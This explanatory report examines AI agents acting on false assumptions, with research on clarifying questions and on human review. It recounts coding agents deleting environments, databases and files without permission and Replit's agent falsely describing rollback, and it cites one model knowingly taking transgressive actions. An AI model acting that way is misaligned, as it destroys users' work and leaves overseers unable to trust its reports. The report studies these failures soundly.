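In mid-December 2025, a system that shows customers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), what they are spending was interrupted for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. The agent reportedly concluded it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

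Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* (2026), Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that it was a coincidence that an AI tool was involved.

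These accounts are compatible on the main point, because Kiro may have chosen to delete the environment and been able to do so only because an engineer's role had too many permissions. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have caused the same interruption, but that doesn't show that a person would have chosen to delete the environment.

Amazon and the Financial Times also disagree about a second incident. The newspaper reported that AWS employees knew of at least two outages involving AI tools. Amazon first told the newspaper that both incidents were user error and that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon's two replies are consistent only if "affected AWS" means that customers noticed.

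Nobody has published what Kiro believed when it acted. It may have believed that the environment was not in use, or that it could rebuild the environment quickly. It may also have had every relevant fact right and judged the interruption acceptable, so a false belief has not been established in this case. A list of the services that depended on the environment would have exposed the first possible error, and a trial rebuild elsewhere would have exposed the second. The conditions that allowed the deletion are better documented. The engineer's permissions were broader than expected and, according to the Financial Times, nobody required a second person's approval. Amazon has since required peer review for production access.

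### Who was to blame?

Crane mainly blamed Cursor and Railway. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) notes that he gave more weight to the surrounding systems than to the model's decision. Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying production environments, but the agent deleted one anyway. Crane rejected the reply that he should have used a better model, because he was already paying for Anthropic's flagship. Written instructions had not stopped this agent or Replit's, and Crane argued that the services an agent uses have to enforce the limits.

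Railway replied that its system had worked in the way customers' scripts depend on. The request carried a valid token, and Railway carried it out. Abdelwahab attributes the deletion to an agent that misinterpreted its task, but he accepts that the old design no longer suits customers who work through agents.

Others blamed the customer. One user, replying to sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* on Railway's forum, wrote that people would be fine if they didn't keep a production key "in a random file like this guy did". Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. That is a reasonable defence of how he handled the token, but it doesn't excuse relying on those backups, because Railway had documented that deleting a volume would also delete its backups.

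Most of the people making these arguments had business interests to protect. Crane had customers who had lost their bookings, Railway sells hosting, and Amazon sells Kiro. They also tend to argue as if one cause ruled out the others. At PocketOS, a check by the agent, a working guardrail in Cursor, a narrower token or a 48-hour delay could each have prevented or reversed the loss, so showing that one party could have stopped the accident doesn't clear the others.

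Railway can prevent more of these accidents than its customers can, and with less effort. Its delay before deleting a volume protects every customer, whatever false belief an agent holds, and scripts can still delete volumes without a person present. Customers can protect themselves only if they foresee the danger, and many people who rely on coding agents don't know enough about databases to do so. The customer is more to blame in the junction case, because keeping a copy of the code on another machine is an old and easy precaution. In Lemos's case, the model acted mostly as a careful person following the project's settings would have.

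Delaying permanent deletion can't prevent every kind of harm. If AWS had kept Kiro's deleted environment for 48 hours, engineers could perhaps have restored it sooner, but the service would still have gone down.

### How often models take destructive actions

Developers report some test results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which includes a test of destructive actions in production. In the table below, the second column gives the failure rates, and the third shows the failures those rates would imply if one task in 1,000 presented a situation like those in the test, a frequency invented for illustration.

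| Model | Failure rate in the test | Failures per 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.0% | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% | 8.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.8% | 0.8 |

Opus 4.6 is the model that deleted PocketOS's database. The improvement is large, but these are Anthropic's own tests, and nobody knows how often such situations occur in ordinary work. If people give safer models more tasks and wider access, the number of accidents could rise even as the failure rate falls.

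Progress has also been uneven. Anthropic reports in the Claude Opus 4.8 system card that the model took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7, yet Opus 4.8 deleted Guillemot's files. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, although it describes the absolute rates as low.

A test of destructive actions doesn't necessarily measure false beliefs. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5, the model sometimes still takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. After examining the model's internal workings, Anthropic concluded that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Better knowledge of junctions or database addresses would do little to prevent such deletions. Developers could make failure rates more informative by reporting separately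 how often the model misidentified the target and how often it identified the target correctly but deleted it without permission.

Independent researchers are building their own tests. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses harmless but vague requests, such as "prepare the directory for a clean run", which an agent could take as permission to delete files it did not create. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) warns against listing the permitted actions in the request. Users rarely provide such a list, and a model that has one only needs to check its actions against it, so the test no longer measures whether the model can work out the limits for itself.

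A test can also miss damage outside the files it checks. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares a project's files before and after the agent's work and records a failure if any original file has disappeared without a request to delete it. If an agent followed a junction (a Windows link to another folder) out of the project and emptied a folder elsewhere on the computer, the comparison would not detect the loss.

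## When a system acts instead of asking

Asking the user a single question might have prevented several of these deletions. But people would soon stop using an agent that asked before every command, so it has to work out which questions are worth interrupting the user for.

### A rule for asking

Suppose an agent is about to act on an assumption. Whether it should ask first depends on four quantities:

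- p is the chance that the assumption is wrong.
- q is the chance that the answer exposes the error, if there is one.
- L is the loss if the agent acts on a wrong assumption.
- c is the cost of asking, in the same units as L.

If the agent doesn't ask, its expected loss is p × L. If it asks, it always pays c, and it still suffers the loss when the assumption is wrong and the answer fails to reveal this. Asking is therefore better when

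c + p × (1 − q) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

p × q × L > c

Imagine an agent that wants to delete a folder it takes to be a spare copy. There is a 2 per cent chance that the folder holds the only copy, which would take 40 hours to rebuild. The user would recognise the mistake nine times in ten, and answering takes two minutes. The question is worth

0.02 × 0.9 × 40 hours = 0.72 hours, or about 43 minutes

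so the agent should ask. It should ask even if the chance of a mistake is only one in a thousand.

The same agent then has to choose between "7 October" and "October 7" in a report. It has a 40 per cent chance of choosing the wrong format, the user certainly knows which is right, and changing the dates later takes a minute. Asking would save an average of 0.4 × 1 × 1 minute, or 24 seconds, but would take two minutes. The agent should therefore choose a format without asking, even though it is less sure about the dates (60 per cent) than about the folder (98 per cent), where it should ask.

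L is the loss that remains after people have undone what they can, so *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares asking first with acting at once and letting the user correct the result. If the folder had a backup that took ten minutes to restore, asking before deleting it would be worth only 11 seconds.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to language-model agents in *Value of Information*. Their method weighs the expected benefit of asking the user a question against the effort it demands of them. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

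In practice, the agent has to estimate these quantities and may estimate them badly. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) adapted the method of Dong and colleagues and compared its estimates of each question's value with a judge's scores. The rank correlation was 0.00, so the estimates were no help in ranking the questions. The adapted method measured how much an answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty, but not how bad an error would be, which is L in the rule.

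### What to ask and what to look up

A system can be unsure what the user means, what the facts are, or what it is allowed to do. These examples extend the invented case of the woman with two hotel bookings in Lisbon.

| What the system is unsure of | Example | Better settled by |
|---|---|---|
| What the user means | Does "sort out the Lisbon trip" mean cancel it or move it? | Asking, unless her earlier messages make it clear |
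| What the facts are | Which booking includes her sister? | Looking, because the hotel's confirmation names the guests |
| What it is allowed to do | May it accept a cancellation fee of €80? | Asking, unless she has already set a limit |

The rule for asking also applies when the system can check for itself, but c is then a few seconds of computing and none of the user's time. Checking first also makes some questions unnecessary. In the folder example, suppose a check would expose nine errors in ten. If it finds nothing wrong, the chance of a mistake falls from 2 to about 0.2 per cent. The two-minute question would then save 4.4 minutes on average, so it is still worth asking, but by a much smaller margin.

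*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents a test in which the request and the records both lack facts that only the user knows. A program calculates how much each missing fact matters to the decision, so no person has to judge whether a question was worth asking.

Permission is the hardest of the three to confirm by looking, because a system may be able to do something that nobody has authorised. For example, the token at PocketOS could delete a volume, although the token's owner had created it for another purpose.

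*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 tasks that agents carry out with software tools and tested what happens when the goal, the context (such as which source to use) or the constraints on what the agent may do are missing. Its 20,160 runs covered five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its context and carry out its commands.

| What was missing | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints |
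|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% |

The last figure is partly a result of the design, since an agent can't be expected to follow a rule it hasn't seen. But when the constraints were only vague, agents still broke them in more than half of the runs. An agent that lacks a constraint usually finishes the work, so the user may not notice that anything went wrong, whereas a missing goal often leaves the work visibly unfinished.

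Huang and colleagues also estimated how the agents would have done with full answers to the questions they did ask. When the goal was missing, the share of tasks they finished would have risen by 24 percentage points. When the constraints were missing, the share of runs in which they kept to them would have risen by only about 5 points, because agents rarely asked about permission.

### How seldom chatbots ask

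*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compares who asks for clarification in real conversations. It uses two collections of chats between people and OpenAI's models, WildChat and Bing Chat, and a third, MultiWOZ, in which a person played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled each turn, and the researchers checked some of its labels against their own.

The paper's finding that models are three times less likely than people to start a clarification compares chatbots, which clarified in 2 per cent of their turns, with their users, who clarified in 6 per cent. Assistants and users have different roles, and the human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2 per cent of their turns.

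Other results are stronger evidence that chatbots ask too few questions. Users corrected a chatbot's misunderstanding in 18 per cent of their turns, compared with 3 per cent for a human assistant. Users also asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots, whereas in MultiWOZ they asked 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. Instead of asking, chatbots often gave people more than they had requested. This happened in 45 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for human assistants. Shaikh and colleagues warn that the tasks differ between collections, so some of these gaps may reflect what people were trying to do.

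A chatbot may fail to ask for clarification even when it can recognise that a question is unclear. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no year. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised ambiguous questions 60 to 80 per cent of the time. When simply given the questions, even the models that asked most often sought clarification in only about 5 per cent of ambiguous cases. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less.

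The gap is real, but the models were worse at recognizing ambiguity than it sounds, because many also labelled clear questions as ambiguous. The models are also fairly old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites an earlier test in which agents tended to make up missing details of a command instead of asking for them.

### What training and tests reward

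*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes the problem to language models learning mainly to answer questions, not to decide when to ask one. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest a more specific cause. When human raters compare two replies during training, they usually judge only the next turn of the conversation. Suppose a user asks who won the football championship. One reply names a team, and the other asks which kind of football the user means. The rater compares a complete answer with a question, without seeing the better answer that the question would have led to.

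Zhang and colleagues call this explanation speculation, but they tested a remedy. Their method has four steps:

1. The model proposes several clarifying questions.
2. Simulated users, each with a different meaning in mind, reply to them.
3. The model answers each user.
4. Training favours the questions that led to the answers the users wanted.

They trained three small models and tested them on 1,960 factual questions. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of the expected answers it found.

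| How the model responded and what it learned from | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asked first, after learning from example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asked first, with added scores for the question alone | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asked first, with added scores for the answer that followed | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Scoring the eventual answer beat scoring the question alone by four to six points, as the explanation predicts. But the comparison is imperfect because the scores for the question alone came from a general-purpose rating model not built for this task. The simulated users also had an advantage over real ones because they knew the right answer before they replied. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still hint at it.

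The training did less to teach models when to ask. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for random choices. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a model for asking a question when a request is ambiguous, such as a request for a company's loss when the table covers both 2018 and 2019. It also grades each clarifying question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer.

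Tests can also discourage systems from asking questions. Most coding benchmarks give the system complete instructions and no one to ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) point out in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores the same as one that would have asked.

### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, measured how much worse coding agents perform when they don't ask for missing information. They had GPT-4o shorten the descriptions of 500 real software problems, which removed details such as error messages. They tested each agent with the full description, with the short one alone, and with the short one plus a simulated user who had the full description and could answer questions.

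The models almost never asked questions unless explicitly instructed to. When their instructions required them to ask, they solved up to 74 per cent more problems than when they worked from the short description alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of the success rate it had with the full description, and Llama 3.1 reached 54 per cent.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues then mixed full and short descriptions to test whether agents could tell which ones called for a question. In a neutral prompt, the researchers told agents that they could ask if anything was unclear, and in a strong one, that asking was critical to success. In this table, "missed" is the share of short descriptions for which the agent asked no questions, and "needless" is the share of full descriptions for which it asked at least one.

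| Model | Missed, neutral prompt | Needless, neutral prompt | Missed, strong prompt | Needless, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved at both with the strong prompt. Llama asked about nearly everything and Qwen never asked, so telling an agent to ask more doesn't reliably make it ask at the right time.

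Claude Sonnet 4 also asked better questions. It averaged about four per problem to Qwen's six and gained almost as much information. It explored the code first and asked only about what it could not find there. The benefit of asking may be smaller in ordinary work, because the simulated user was probably more cooperative than a real one and the shortened descriptions left out more detail than most vague reports do.

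In HiL-Bench, agents discover most of the gaps only after they start working. Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI prepared 300 tasks with three to five gaps each. In one task, agents must find the number of "quick pit stops" without being told how quick. The agents could ask a simulated colleague questions. The table shows how often they succeeded at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, with gaps | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, with gaps |
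|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

These drops are larger than ordinary users would see, because Trinh and colleagues chose gaps that an agent could not fill by guessing or searching. When they analysed the failures, they found that the GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing, while Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. An agent often has to look around before it can know what to ask. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61 per cent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11 per cent when it could not.

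Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. After training, it asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests it learned something general about when to ask.

Newer models still do not ask often. In runs that Huang and colleagues published in October 2026, agents asked in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of incomplete tasks in three harnesses and in 26.6 per cent in the fourth. The harness affected the rate more than the model did, so a company can change how often its coding product asks without training a new model.

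Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 real-world sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. According to second-hand figures from the software company Cosmic, Claude Code asked questions in 16.4 per cent of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1 per cent.

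Anthropic attributes 35 per cent of these stops to offering a choice between approaches, 11 per cent to seeking approval before an action and only 13 per cent to clarifying vague or incomplete requests. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, and the pattern suggests that Claude can recognise some of its own uncertainty. But Claude classified the sessions, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. The data also do not show how often Claude failed to ask when it should have.

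### The case against more questions

An answer may take far longer to arrive than to write. If an agent working overnight stops at 11 p.m. to ask about a folder, the user may find eight hours later that it has done no more work. Under the rule, a question worth 43 minutes does not justify an eight-hour delay. The agent can avoid most of that delay by leaving the folder alone, continuing with the rest of the work and asking in the morning.

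Frequent questions also irritate people, who may start to approve everything without reading it. A question therefore does more harm when many others came before it. *Ask Less, Ask Better* limits how many times an agent can interrupt per session, so the agent must save its interruptions for the most important questions.

Asking more questions does not always produce better answers. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) compared ways of handling ambiguous factual questions. A strategy that relied on clarifying questions cut the average number of wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28, but accuracy fell from 63.5 to 59.8 per cent and conversations became more than twice as long. Many of the clarifying questions were repetitive or irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues found that asking improved answers, but they allowed only one question and had trained their models to ask a useful one.

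Some users can't answer the system's questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that the person reporting a problem was unlikely to know. This lowers q in the rule. If the folder's owner doesn't understand the question and would catch the mistake only one time in 25, asking would save 1.9 minutes on average. Asking takes two minutes, so it is no longer justified.

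An agent can raise q again by stating its assumption in the question, which gives the user something to correct. Jason Lemkin, the Replit user, could have answered "The database looks empty. Is that right?" without knowing what `npm run db:push` does.

### Would a question have helped?

It is fair to blame these harms on a system's failure to ask only if somebody could have given a useful answer, so this cause may be less common than it looks.

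| Case | Would a question have helped? |
|---|---|
| Bromide poisoning | Probably. The man could have said that he meant to eat it |
| Air Canada's refund rule | Only if the chatbot had asked the airline's staff, since the passenger did not know the rule |
| Cursor's login policy | Only if the bot had asked the company's staff, who knew there was no such rule |
| New York's MyCity chatbot | Only if it had asked someone who knew the law, since business owners were using it to find out |
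| Invented words in transcripts | Perhaps. The speaker could have denied saying them, if still present |
| False warning of suicidal thoughts | Yes. The social worker knew the client had not mentioned them |
| "Hold the kidney medicine" | Yes. The clinician could have said whether to stop or continue |
| "I" and "we" in an Afghan asylum claim | Yes. The applicant knew whether she had been alone |
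| "Good morning" arrest | Yes. The man could have explained his caption |
| Cruise robotaxi | Perhaps, if it had waited about three seconds to reach a remote assistant |
| Gemini CLI's lost files | No. The user did not know that the new folder was missing |
| Replit's deletion | Yes. Lemkin knew the database was supposed to contain records |
| Replit's false claim about rollback | No. Lemkin did not know how rollback worked |
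| PocketOS | Probably. Crane could have refused to let the agent delete a volume |
| Lemos's live database | Probably not. The project's own settings gave the wrong address |
| Files behind junctions | Probably not. The developer had already asked for the old mirror to go |
| Deleted home folders | No. Users could not know what the agent's variable would mean when the command ran |

Asking the user, or the person whose words the system was handling, would probably have helped in seven of these 17 rows. In the five marked "no" or "probably not", the system could have checked for itself, for example by listing the folders, searching the documentation or printing the files it was about to delete. The claim is therefore true of many cases, but failing to check explains at least as much as failing to ask.

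A system also has to suspect that something is wrong before it asks. In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the doctors presume that a medical professional would have asked why someone wanted to replace chloride. A professional might ask because the request is odd, even without doubting the chemistry. A system that sees nothing odd will put p at zero, so under the rule it will never ask, however large the possible loss.

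Developers could deal with this by making an agent assume some minimum chance of error before it does anything irreversible. For the folder that would take 40 hours to rebuild, a minimum of one in a thousand would justify a two-minute question. This need not mean constant interruptions, since Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents take through its public service appear irreversible. But the agent would still have to recognise those actions, and neither `move` nor `prisma migrate diff` looks like a command that deletes anything.

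## Why human review often misses the error

Many organisations respond to concerns about AI errors by promising that a person will check the output. Ontario's minister said this about AI scribes, and coding agents that ask for permission rely on the same idea. To catch a false belief, a reviewer needs access to the source, enough time and knowledge, and some reason to doubt the output.

Reviewers can lack the evidence, time or knowledge they need to catch an error. A doctor can't compare a note with a recording that the software has deleted. In simulations covered by *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, which would add up to an hour and a half a day for a doctor with 20 patients. Some reviewers of code, like the Replit user Jason Lemkin, don't write code themselves.

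Errors are especially hard to catch when the reviewer doesn't know the language. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations that contained 20 interpreter errors. The first scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and the second carried 12. Ten of the 20 errors were in relaying the patient's words, and the first scribe repeated eight of these while the second repeated all ten. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would check such a note against what the interpreter said and find that they match.

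A reviewer may also have no reason to doubt a draft. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make a language model's advice more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds this plausible but identified no studies that had tested it directly. Rarity also makes errors easier to miss. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found one invented passage. At that rate, a doctor who spent 4.5 minutes editing each draft would work for nearly four hours per invented passage, and would be right to trust that the other 49 drafts contained none.

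### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, West Midlands Police wrote an intelligence report that mentioned a football match that never took place. The Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November, and the city's Safety Advisory Group had to advise on whether visiting fans could attend. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, examined the force's evidence in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*. The Home Affairs Committee, a committee of MPs, published its own findings in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

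The police wrote in their report that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that day. The invented match came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that the force had not authorised its staff to use. The case passes the working test because, if the match had been real, a record of it would have been harmless and the police could have used it to work out whom to ask about the fans. Copilot's answer and the question behind it don't seem to be public, so it is unclear whether Copilot misread a source or had none.

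Several people could have caught the error. The IOPC, the police watchdog, is investigating an allegation that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The "silver" commander, who was in charge of operational planning, prepared the report, and Cooke found that the most senior level of the force had approved it. The officer in charge of intelligence took no part in preparing it, and some of the material bypassed the force's intelligence unit. The report then went to the Safety Advisory Group, which the Home Affairs Committee criticised for not challenging the police's evidence enough.

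The chief constable, Craig Guildford, did not know that an AI tool had supplied the match. The match was also a passing detail in a report of eight or nine pages, and he later told MPs it was irrelevant. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing view, had influenced the force's assessment of Maccabi's fans. Someone who already expects trouble from a club's fans has little reason to look up its old fixtures. A quick search of West Ham's results or a call to London's Metropolitan Police would have exposed the error.

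People outside the force found the mistake. Somebody leaked the report, and on 23 November The Sunday Times wrote that Dutch police did not recognise parts of the report's account of disorder at a 2024 Maccabi match in Amsterdam. The Jewish Chronicle (2025) reports that on 1 December Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs that the West Ham match had never happened. Guildford blamed "social media scraping" and denied that the force had used AI. On 6 January he repeated the denial and blamed a Google search. But another interviewee told Cooke's inspectors that the match came from Copilot, and on 12 January Guildford wrote to MPs to correct his evidence. The Committee concluded that he had not misled it intentionally, but it criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

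The invented match can't have caused the original ban. The advisory group made that decision on 16 October, and the report that mentioned the match was for a meeting on 24 October, when the group was to reconsider it. The ban stayed in force, so the report may have helped to sustain it.

Other claims from Copilot may have mattered more. The Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query. In a letter of 10 October, six days before the ban, police included some information from an AI search. They also claimed that people had been "thrown into the river", but the Committee does not say whether that claim came from Copilot. Dutch police told Cooke that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The force also had genuine intelligence that the match was high-risk, so the fans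 might have been banned even if no one had used AI.

The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said on 14 January she had lost confidence in Guildford (The Irish Times, *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief*, 2026). He retired that Friday (The Independent, *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*). In August the IOPC announced an investigation into the conduct of Guildford, three officers and the staff member. It has not yet decided whether any of them has a case to answer. The force has suspended its use of Copilot, according to the news aggregator Particle.news (*West Midlands Police Halts Copilot and Unveils Operation Strive After Fan‑Ban Failings*).

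### Clinicians who follow wrong advice

Reviewers can accept a machine's mistake even with the evidence in view, a tendency called automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two types of error that result. People may follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or fail to act because the system did not prompt them. For example, a doctor reviewing an AI-drafted note might sign an invented sentence or overlook a missing symptom.

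The clearest estimate in *Augmentation or erosion?* comes from an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
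|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so these figures don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. Radiologists might also lose trust in a real product that was wrong as often as these suggestions were.

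Reviewers with more training seem less prone to automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a randomised simulation in which 20 trainee radiologists assessed written breast-imaging cases. The more advanced trainees' odds of automation bias were about a tenth of the others', but the sample is too small for a reliable estimate.

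*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulation in which 223 health professionals made accurate decisions much more often with correct AI support, but were less accurate with incorrect recommendations than without AI. It adds that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to check.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) suggests that citing a source can make reviewers more likely to miss an error. Forty-six physicians gave 736 answers to medical questions, first alone and then with a language model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They also judged whether the model's cited sources supported its answer.

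| How physicians responded to the model | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted its advice when it was correct | 34% | 77% |
| Resisted its advice when it was wrong | 92% | 35% |

The physicians did better with the model overall, but they were much less likely to reject a wrong answer when a source seemed to support it. The researchers apparently did not assign the supporting sources at random. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to think its source supported it, so the citation may not explain the whole difference.

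Explanations do not reliably help reviewers catch errors either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors saw the AI system's opinion either first or as a second opinion. Doctors did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but doctors and the AI system together did not clearly outperform the AI system alone. If doctors had reliably kept the system's right answers and rejected its wrong ones, the combination should have outperformed the system.

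Some evidence from real clinics suggests that doctors don't widely copy AI output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot assisted consultations with specialists. A classifier could barely tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, which suggests that the doctors were not simply adopting its output. But the comparison doesn't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

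### Errors that clinicians remove from drafts

The single invented passage in the emergency department audit described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians each wrote a discharge note from the draft containing it. Five removed the passage, and the least experienced left it in.

The same audit found six omissions. The six physicians had written 36 notes by hand for the same cases, and 21 of those notes left out the same item, so the missing details may have been minor. *For the record* points out that omissions are still harder to catch than inventions, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

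*For the record* also cites a much larger improvement in notes made with speech recognition, where human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent, about an eighth of the original rate.

Rates like these are hard to measure in ordinary work. In a pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them for errors, but because they graded their own notes, they could report only the errors they noticed.

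### Why people approve an agent's commands

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

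Each extra approval request makes the others less effective, because users who read carefully so rarely find a problem. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a request takes 20 seconds to read properly. The user would have to read for more than five and a half hours to catch one dangerous command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Many also turn the requests off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions.

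Users are much more critical of plans than of permission requests, and reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. With a plan, they make one decision about work they care about, whereas a permission request may show only a command they don't understand. But users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't measure how many errors they catch.

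The testers were not protecting their own files and may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the results, since it was making an automated alternative the default.

### Review designed for the task

Supporters of human review can fairly reply that we learn little about a good check from a badly designed one. Their best example comes from pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists made diagnoses both with and without an AI system.

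| Result with AI assistance | Diagnoses | Share of 5,264 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI and still correct | 4,327 | 82.2% |
| Wrong without AI, then correct | 477 | 9.1% |
| Less accurate with AI | 32 | 0.6% |

Improvements outnumbered losses by about 15 to one, and only 12 cases met the study's strict definition of harm from a pathologist adopting an AI error. The remaining 8 per cent of diagnoses were presumably wrong both times.

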